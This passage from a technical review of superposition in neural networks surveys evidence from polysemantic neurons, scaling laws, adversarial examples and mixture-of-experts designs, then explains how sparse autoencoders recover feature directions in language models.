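Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many other things. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. Other phrases could activate one of the neurons more strongly, but their sums were lower. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

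Two-word phrases are an unusually easy case, because only one can end at any given token. Two features that share a dimension can cancel each other out when both are present, but the readout never has to handle two phrases at once. A property such as being in French is harder, because the evidence for it builds up gradually over a text and it can occur together with many other properties.

The weights also provide some indirect evidence of superposition. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, long feature directions and negative biases suppressed interference. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias, and found that the products were unusually negative in the early layers of every model. They infer that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. But early neurons could presumably have large weights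 and negative biases for other reasons.

In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to be monosemantic. For example, one responded to French text and another to code in the programming language Go. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%, with almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, doing the same raised the loss by only 0.2%. These ablations show that the models use their French neurons, but they don't test whether a model uses the combination of three neurons that identifies "social security".

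A property that takes several neurons to read isn't necessarily in superposition. A layer might represent "is an athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport, which researchers can detect because only one of those neurons is active for each athlete. It is harder to tell whether "is a living female footballer" is in superposition, since a probe might be adding up separate monosemantic neurons for "is alive", "is female" and "plays football".

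The study also did not count more features than neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues say is necessary to show superposition conclusively. They tested a little over 100 properties, while a single layer of their smallest model has about 2,000 neurons. They argue instead that the features must outnumber the neurons, because text contains so many phrases, facts and names. GPT-3, for example, has about five million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what the model stores, and it assumes that each person needs a separate feature.

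### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap, because orthogonal feature directions can be rotated away from the neuron axes. If the features in Pythia had been rotated arbitrarily, neurons would be no better than random directions at identifying a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions from each of five random sets of axes. The neurons did better, which rules out an arbitrary rotation of the whole layer, but small groups of features could still share a few neurons while remaining orthogonal to each other. Image networks may differ from Pythia. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

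Features might also end up on the same neuron by accident. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that random starting weights can lead to polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough capacity for all its features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature settles on whichever neuron responded to it most strongly before training. About 50 pairs of features would then share a neuron, even though nine tenths of the neurons would have no feature. Measuring angles wouldn't distinguish this accidental sharing from sharing caused by a lack of neurons, because the features' directions overlap in both cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons, and that comparison is missing for trained networks.

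Accidental sharing could explain the occasional neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but it could hardly explain layers in which many neurons respond to dozens of unrelated phrases. In the illustration, only one or two of the 10,000 neurons would have three or more features by chance.

There is a more basic problem with judging neurons by the inputs that activate them most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was random or contained the strongest examples for some direction. Both found a pattern in:

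- 80% of the sets for individual coordinates of the activation vector
- 82% of the sets for random directions
- 14% of the random sets

The samples were small, at 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but random directions looked as meaningful as the coordinates. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For one coordinate, the strongest examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were sentences beginning with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

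Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, and each collection of texts occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other within a collection but differ between collections. A researcher who pooled the collections might call the coordinate polysemantic, with three unrelated meanings, when it isn't a feature direction.

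These coordinates belong to a layer's output, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. There is little reason to expect the axes of that output to be special, so it isn't surprising that they did no better than random directions. Top examples can be misleading for real neurons too. Anyone who looked only at the 20 strongest examples for the "prime factors" neuron would have mistaken it for a detector of German word fragments.

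A neuron that responds to "bank" in both its financial and river senses may be detecting the word itself rather than storing two compressed concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this explanation with 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the neurons' activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

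Measures that treat any overlap between neurons as polysemanticity can therefore overcount it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. For favourable and unfavourable film reviews in the IMDB dataset, the most active neurons in GPT-2 overlapped by more than 60%, against 30% expected by chance. But the two classes share most of their vocabulary and subject matter, so a neuron could easily be active for both without responding to anything unrelated.

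When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard score to allow for neurons that detect particular words, about 10% of the GPT-2 neurons that had counted as polysemantic no longer did. They consider this a conservative lower bound. The effect of word form was strongest in GPT-2's early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues also expect the most superposition, so estimates based on overlapping activations may be too high there. The compound-word results don't have this problem. Every comparison passage ended with either "social" and a different word or a different word and "security", so a neuron that detected only one of the two words would have failed the test.

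## Loss, adversarial examples and architecture: testing what superposition predicts

Researchers can test some consequences of superposition without first identifying a trained network's features. If interference between features causes errors, wider layers should make fewer of them. An attacker should be able to exploit the overlaps between features, and a design that removes the reason for sharing dimensions should reduce superposition. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though other mechanisms could produce many of the same results.

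### Width and loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. As models grow, the loss falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling in size cuts the reducible part of the loss by about the same fraction. Researchers call this a neural scaling law and disagree about its cause. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute part of it to interference.

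The experiments use the compression network of Elhage and colleagues, but make some features more common than others. The i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, so a larger α means that a few features dominate. Adjusting the weight decay changes how many features the network stores, while the data stays the same. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature vectors, which makes the network drop rare features. A reversed version pulls every vector towards length 1, so the network keeps nearly all the features.

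Suppose first that the network stores only the n most common features and gives them perpendicular directions. All the loss then comes from the dropped features, each of which contributes in proportion to its frequency:

$$L \propto \sum_{i=n+1}^{N} \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}} \propto n^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

The last step requires α to be above 1 and N to be much larger than n. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

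If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from overlaps instead. An active feature j with value 1 adds a squared error of $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2$ to the reading of each inactive feature i. For well-spread directions, this averages about 1/n when N is much larger than n, so

$$L \propto \frac{1}{n}$$

Doubling the width n now halves the loss, whatever the exact frequencies. The ReLU and the biases remove some of the interference, but this changes only the constant in front of 1/n, not the exponent. In the trained networks, the number of active features also affected only the constant.

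The rule changes when frequencies are very unequal. Only about n²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps near the minimum, so rarer features have larger overlaps. In the trained networks, the exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5. Liu and colleagues observed that this formula fits and can explain its two extremes, but they haven't derived it.

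To apply the theory to language models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the last activation vector into a score for every token. Their models came from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/n. They then fitted the loss with

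$$L = \frac{C}{n^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that width can't remove, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

Both exponents are much closer to the prediction with overlap than to the one without it. Token frequencies in real text have an α of about 1, so dropping the rare tokens would give a loss proportional to ln(N/n). With 50,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by only 18% if the model dropped rare tokens, but by about half if the loss came from interference.

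The measured overlaps are weaker evidence. The directions for 50,000 tokens can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so the trend would appear even if training hadn't arranged the directions. The measurement also covers only the output layer, as Shi and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues didn't measure overlaps between features in the middle of a model, such as "is in French", which are not tokens.

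Wider models usually have more layers too, so some of the fall in loss must come from the extra processing. Liu and colleagues argue that in a well-proportioned model the losses from limited width and limited depth should be about equal, so both would follow a similar curve. That would explain why the fit works, but it also means the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

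Other theories predict the same exponent without any overlap. If n parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, averaging their outputs gives a squared error proportional to 1/n. Liu and colleagues reply that this mainly applies to networks with more capacity than their task needs. Training language models of the same width with different amounts of superposition and comparing their losses would be a more direct test. In the small networks, more superposition gave a lower loss. For language models, Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, a design that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster, but fixed lengths could help training for reasons unrelated to superposition.

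### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, but a network gets it wrong. Interference partly cancels on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose many tiny changes whose interference adds up in the same direction.

If an attacker changes each feature value by $\delta_j$, the reading of feature i changes by $\sum_j \delta_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$. For a set of changes with total length ε, the effect is largest when each $\delta_j$ is proportional to its overlap with feature i. With N well-spread directions of length 1, the reading then moves by

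$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2} \approx \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}$$

For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of the ratio of features to dimensions is about 16. Changes to the feature values with a total length of 0.1 can therefore move one reading by about 1.6, enough to make an inactive feature look fully active, even though a typical feature value changes by only 0.0001. A random change of the same length would typically move the reading by less than 0.002. Without overlap, an attacker could move it by at most 0.1. These figures assume that the attacker can adjust every feature separately, which may not be possible by changing pixels or words.

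Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their small networks with attacks up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. When they trained networks on attacked inputs, superposition decreased, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as long as the input.

They varied superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, which also changes the task. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used tighter controls. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A network compresses the evidence into n dimensions and gives every class a score. Because the experimenters know how much evidence each input contains for each class, they can check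 that an attack fooled the network without changing the correct answer.

In this network, the most effective attack from class a to class b is

$$\delta \propto E^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

where the matrix E writes the input into the layer, and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions of the two classes. The attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how far that class's direction overlaps with $w_b - w_a$. It therefore also changes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with a or b.

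Attacks found by a standard gradient search closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. On its own, that isn't evidence for superposition, because the formula holds for any network of this linear kind. The controls are more informative:

- When the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.
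- When the width stayed fixed, adding classes steadily reduced the network's accuracy under attack.
- When the experimenters forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the rest, attacks between other classes left the evidence for that class alone.

The same account explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%, and correlating them in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to appear together, raised it to 98%. The ring forced every network into nearly the same arrangement apart from a rotation, and a rotation doesn't change which attack is best.

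Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

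Overlap therefore shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow. But Shi and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Giving every class its own dimension didn't protect the classifiers, so there must be another weakness, either in earlier layers or unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

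They found a similar effect without a narrow layer by increasing weight decay. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Liu and colleagues used weight decay to *reduce* superposition, but they counted how many features a network stored. The image classifiers had to keep the same ten classes, and represented them in fewer dimensions.

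Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability to the type of attack Elhage and colleagues used. With a gradient-based attack, vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so vulnerability depends on the arrangement of features as well as their number. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs lowered the number of features per dimension.

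To test a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't count the network's features, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

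There is at least one other explanation. If training against attacks confines the activation vectors to fewer dimensions, a handful of learned directions will rebuild them more accurately, even if the features are just as crowded within those dimensions. In a second result, from the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack increased the average number of active autoencoder directions from 126 to 351. Interference would cause such an increase, but an autoencoder might also use more directions for any activation vector unlike those it was trained on.

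Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used another measure and got a different answer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, but then calculated the entropy of how its activity is divided among the learned directions and converted this into an effective number of features. Four directions with equal shares of the activity count as four features, while one direction with 97% and three with 1% each count as about 1.2. By this measure, a layer is in superposition if its effective number of features exceeds its number of dimensions.

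By this measure, training against attacks reduced superposition when the task was hard for the size of the network, and could increase it when the network had capacity to spare. If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, networks should not become more robust while superposition increases. The conflict may come from the measures, though, because reconstruction error and the effective number of features can move in different directions. Neither directly measures how much the network's own feature directions overlap.

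In one older explanation for adversarial examples, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but are easy to disturb. Their evidence is that networks trained on attacked images with the attacker's false labels can learn to classify ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis reply that these attacks contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, so a network could learn from them whether this explanation or superposition is correct. To settle the question, researchers would need to change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing anything else, and Gorton and Lewis say no method for this exists.

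### Designs that should reduce sharing

An ordinary (dense) network computes every neuron on every input, even though most features are absent. Sharing neurons between features puts otherwise idle neurons to use. Elhage and colleagues argued that this advantage would disappear if a network only had to compute its active neurons. A neuron that serves ten rare features could then be split into ten separate neurons, which would need about the same amount of computation and avoid interference.

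Superposition is easy to remove if performance doesn't matter. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from their small networks by penalizing the size of the activations, but the loss went up. Can a different design reduce superposition with little or no increase in loss?

One approach changes the weights. Dense weights let every feature affect every neuron, while weight-sparse training keeps most weights at zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists weight-sparse training among methods for making networks interpretable by design, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers this way in 2025. Another approach changes the activation function. The softmax linear units that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 multiply each neuron's input by a factor that is largest for the neurons with the highest inputs, so strong neurons suppress weak ones.

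Either change could make individual neurons easier to interpret without reducing superposition, because features that were already perpendicular might line up with the neurons. The network might also drop its rarer features. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare both the number of features each network stores and its loss.

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to using compute only for active neurons. They divide a layer into blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few to process each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would show less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, but Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested it in small networks that compress and rebuild features in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025).

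One experiment compared a dense network, which had 20 dimensions for 100 features, with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. The networks with experts tended to store only about as many features as they had dimensions.

However, the dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. At least part of the reduction in superposition therefore came from storing fewer features rather than storing the same features with less overlap. The measure may also be flawed. It weights each expert by its share of the router's output and then divides by the number of experts active at once. If the shares already add up to 1, as the description suggests, this division lowers the scores of the networks with two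 and five active experts. It doesn't affect the network with four experts, because only one was active at a time, and that network also scored below the dense one.

When the same dimensions are divided among experts, fewer dimensions are active on each input. But the prediction is about networks that use equal computation. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this case in even smaller networks, with two or three features. Each expert had as many dimensions as the whole dense network, and only one expert was active at a time. Some experts stored features with much less overlap, and the sharp boundaries in the dense network's phase diagram disappeared. These networks had more dimensions in total, which could explain the result, but the prediction relies on having more dimensions without more computation.

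Routing doesn't guarantee that experts store separate features. In a larger experiment with 100 features and ten experts per network, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap when the router started from ordinary random weights. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a theoretical network that avoids superposition entirely by having a separate expert for every combination of active features. With five of 100 features active, it would need about 75 million experts. None of these experiments involved a language model, and the authors are unsure whether the results carry over to one.

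A final test splits neurons instead of grouping them. According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) replaced neurons with several smaller ones, each with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when many features had to share each neuron. Accuracy also improved in image networks.

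Kong and colleagues credit the improvement to fewer collisions between features. Splitting the connections at random worked almost as well as splitting them deliberately, which is compatible with their explanation. If a neuron's connections are divided at random among four smaller neurons, two features that shared the original neuron stay together only about a quarter of the time. But every split also gives the network more nonlinear functions, which could improve accuracy even if collisions did no harm. A split that added just as many neurons but kept the colliding features together would distinguish between the two explanations.

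## How sparse autoencoders estimate the feature directions

Researchers can easily record a language model's activation vectors, but they don't know the feature directions $w_i$ or the feature values $f_i$ that make up those vectors. To estimate both, they assume the features are sparse and look for a set of directions that lets them rebuild each activation vector from only a few of the directions.

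Arora and colleagues solved the same problem for word vectors by searching separately for the best few directions for each word. A language model produces an activation vector for every token, so running a separate search for each vector would be slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that replaces the search with a single layer.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, they report that neurons were still polysemantic even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token with certainty but splits its probability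 evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues therefore turned to decomposing the activations of models that were already trained.

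### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has m latents, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. It processes each activation vector in two steps:

1. The encoder gives each latent a value. Latent i has a readout vector $v_i$ and a bias $b_i$, and its value is
$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle v_i, h \rangle + b_i)$$
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, plus a constant vector c:
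$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts the readout vectors, directions and constants to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

averaged over a very large number of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which makes every active latent costly, and λ sets how costly. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

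The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary. If the autoencoder works as intended, each $d_i$ is close to some feature direction $w_i$, and $z_i$ is close to that feature's value. However, the loss does not measure how the language model later uses the activation vector, or whether anyone can understand the latents.

Compressed sensing minimises the same sum of absolute values, but it starts with known directions, while an SAE has to learn them. Even with a perfect dictionary, an SAE's single ReLU layer can estimate some combinations of features incorrectly. Bricken and colleagues considered this weakness an advantage, because a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't extract. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

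### Rebuilding a vector from two latents

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and an SAE has learned three latents with these directions and readout vectors, with all biases and the constant vector at zero:

| Latent | Direction | Readout vector |
|---|---|---|
| is in French | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| is a question | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| is about chess | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

A French question produces the activation vector (2.6, 0.8). The encoder's dot products are

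- French: 2.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 2
- question: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1
- chess: −2.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −2.56, which the ReLU turns into 0

The decoder then computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is the original vector. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.3, all of it from the penalty.

The first two readout vectors differ from the corresponding directions because those directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Reading each latent along its own direction would give 2.6 and 2.2 instead of 2 and 1, and the rebuilt vector would be (3.92, 1.76).

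### Shrunken values

The L1 penalty has a side effect. If a single latent with true value f is active, the SAE's best choice of z minimises $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives

$$z = f - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Lowering z slightly below f barely increases the squared error but reduces the penalty in proportion to the decrease. With λ = 0.4, a value of 1 becomes 0.8, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.1, and any value below 0.2 becomes 0.

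Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs at OpenAI. For each activation vector, they kept the same set of active latents and searched for the latent values that best reconstructed the vector. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these values were on average larger than the encoder's.

A penalty on the *number* of active latents wouldn't shrink their values, since a latent counts the same whether its value is 0.8 or 1. But the number changes only in jumps, so ordinary gradient training can't reduce it gradually. Two common methods address this problem.

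TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This sets the number of active latents directly, so the loss needs no penalty and the shrinkage disappears. In the example above, k = 2 would keep the values 2 and 1 as they are. For the same number of active latents, TopK SAEs also reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than ReLU SAEs, and correcting the ReLU SAEs' shrunken values removed only part of the difference. But TopK gives every token exactly k latents, however simple or complicated the token is. A later variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

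JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If interference often produces readings of up to 0.3, a ReLU needs a bias of −0.3 to remove them, which also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the same interference and leaves the reading of 1 unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) train SAEs with JumpReLUs and a penalty on the number of active latents. They replace the jump with a smooth step when they calculate gradients.

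Another variant, the Matryoshka SAE, changes the dictionary instead of the activation function. It trains several nested dictionaries, so that the first thousand latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. This should make the early latents represent general properties and the later ones represent details.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it is never active. Its dot product plus its bias is then below zero on every input, so the ReLU outputs 0. Small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so there is no gradient to revive it. TopK doesn't solve this, because a latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient either. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, which wastes most of the computation.

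Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activation vectors that the SAE rebuilt poorly. Gao and colleagues initially set each latent's readout vector equal to its direction, and added a second loss term that trains the dead latents to rebuild the error the live ones leave.

### The first demonstrations

Two groups showed in the autumn of 2023 that SAEs find interpretable latents in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used the same vectors in the encoder and decoder, which halves the memory an SAE needs.

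To score a latent, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe it from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On average, the latents scored higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. They suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the latents there are harder to describe because they mostly concern the model's output.

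The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring description combined "the number 5" with personal names.

They also tested whether the model used the latents. In a sentence such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the next word should be "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents, and copied their values into the original run a few at a time. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to change the model's predictions by the same amount. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the sparsity evidently mattered.

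Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a smaller model in more detail. The model was a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096.

One of the researchers rated how well a single explanation fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from all levels of activation, not just the strongest, which avoids the problem that made the "prime factors" neuron look like a detector of German word fragments. He scored 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but the scores come from one rater, who was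 also an author.

Automated ratings also favored latents over neurons. Anthropic's model Claude described each latent or neuron and then predicted its activity on new text, and its predictions were much better for latents. In another test, Claude used the description to judge whether the latent or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. This second test is a useful check because the SAE never received any information about the output of the model being studied.

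Weak activations matched the explanations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues think some latents may point slightly away from the correct direction.

### A feature that no neuron shows

One of the 4,096 latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data, but it accounted for 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Subtracting the latent from the activation vector made Arabic tokens less likely, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce them.

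Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script only once, in a neuron whose other examples were almost all English. The latent's direction had sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative. The neuron with the activity most similar to the latent's responded to a mixture of languages other than English. It makes sense for languages to share a neuron, since a text is rarely in two languages at once.

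A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity on the same text correlated at 0.91 with that of the first transformer's latent. So the latent isn't an accident of one training run, although any method that responds to common patterns in text might find Arabic script in both models. The tests of the model's output are better evidence that the model uses this direction. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent, along with ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, because they are easy to check, so these examples don't show how good a typical latent is.

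The full dictionary also missed some of the information in the neurons' activations. When Bricken and colleagues replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer normally provides. A larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents, kept 94.5%.

### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead.

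Replacing GPT-4's activation vectors with the SAE's output still made its predictions worse, so that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the residual stream to zero, the same SAE scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues consider that measure too generous, because setting the residual stream to zero harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

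The error fell smoothly as dictionaries grew, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results much better than one that fell to zero. Some of the remaining error may be noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations, many latents, especially those for GPT-4, still responded to a mixture of things.

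### What the method assumes

An SAE reconstructs activation vectors as sums of directions, so it assumes that features are linear. If a model represents a feature nonlinearly, an SAE will still produce latents for it, perhaps several that each cover part of it.

Sparse autoencoders also rely on features being sparse. Representing a property that is present in most text adds to the sparsity penalty on nearly every token, or takes up one of the k features allowed to be active, however important the property is to the model.

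An SAE is usually trained on the activations of one layer at a time. If a model computes a feature partly in one layer and partly in another, neither layer's activations contain all of it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It was one reason they trained their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, which collects the output of all earlier layers. Crosscoders learn one set of latents for several layers. Transcoders predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so their latents describe what the layer computes as well as what it stores.

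### When the learned directions are the true ones

Even if all these assumptions hold, a low loss doesn't guarantee the right directions. An autoencoder with 2n latents can rebuild any activation vector perfectly without learning anything about the features, by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when there are more latents than features, many different solutions can have the same negligible reconstruction error. It gives an example with four features in which the directions of one such solution match none of the true ones.

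Their proof covers only reconstruction error. A sparsity penalty would count against the solution with 2n latents, because about half of them are active on every input. But a sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong solution. In the example above, the French question had latent values of 2 and 1, which sum to 3. If French questions always produced the vector (2.6, 0.8), one extra latent pointing in that direction could rebuild it with a value of 2.72. The penalty would be lower, with one latent active instead of two, even though the model stores two separate features. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible direction and rebuild any vector with a single active latent, without revealing any structure.

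Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two latents and two features, whose directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first latent responds to both features and rebuilds each as (½, ½), while the second is dead. The total squared error is 1, although a correct dictionary would have none. No adjustment to the first latent can reduce the error, because one direction can't rebuild two perpendicular features. Reducing it requires reviving the second latent, which explains why resetting dead latents helps. A similar argument applies to absorption, in which a general latent fails to respond to some inputs that it should, and a more specific latent responds instead.

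Under strict conditions, minimising an SAE's loss is guaranteed to recover the true feature directions. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty and uses the same vectors for reading and writing. They prove that the true directions minimise its loss as features become so rare that almost no input has more than one active. If the number of latents also equals the number of features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents.

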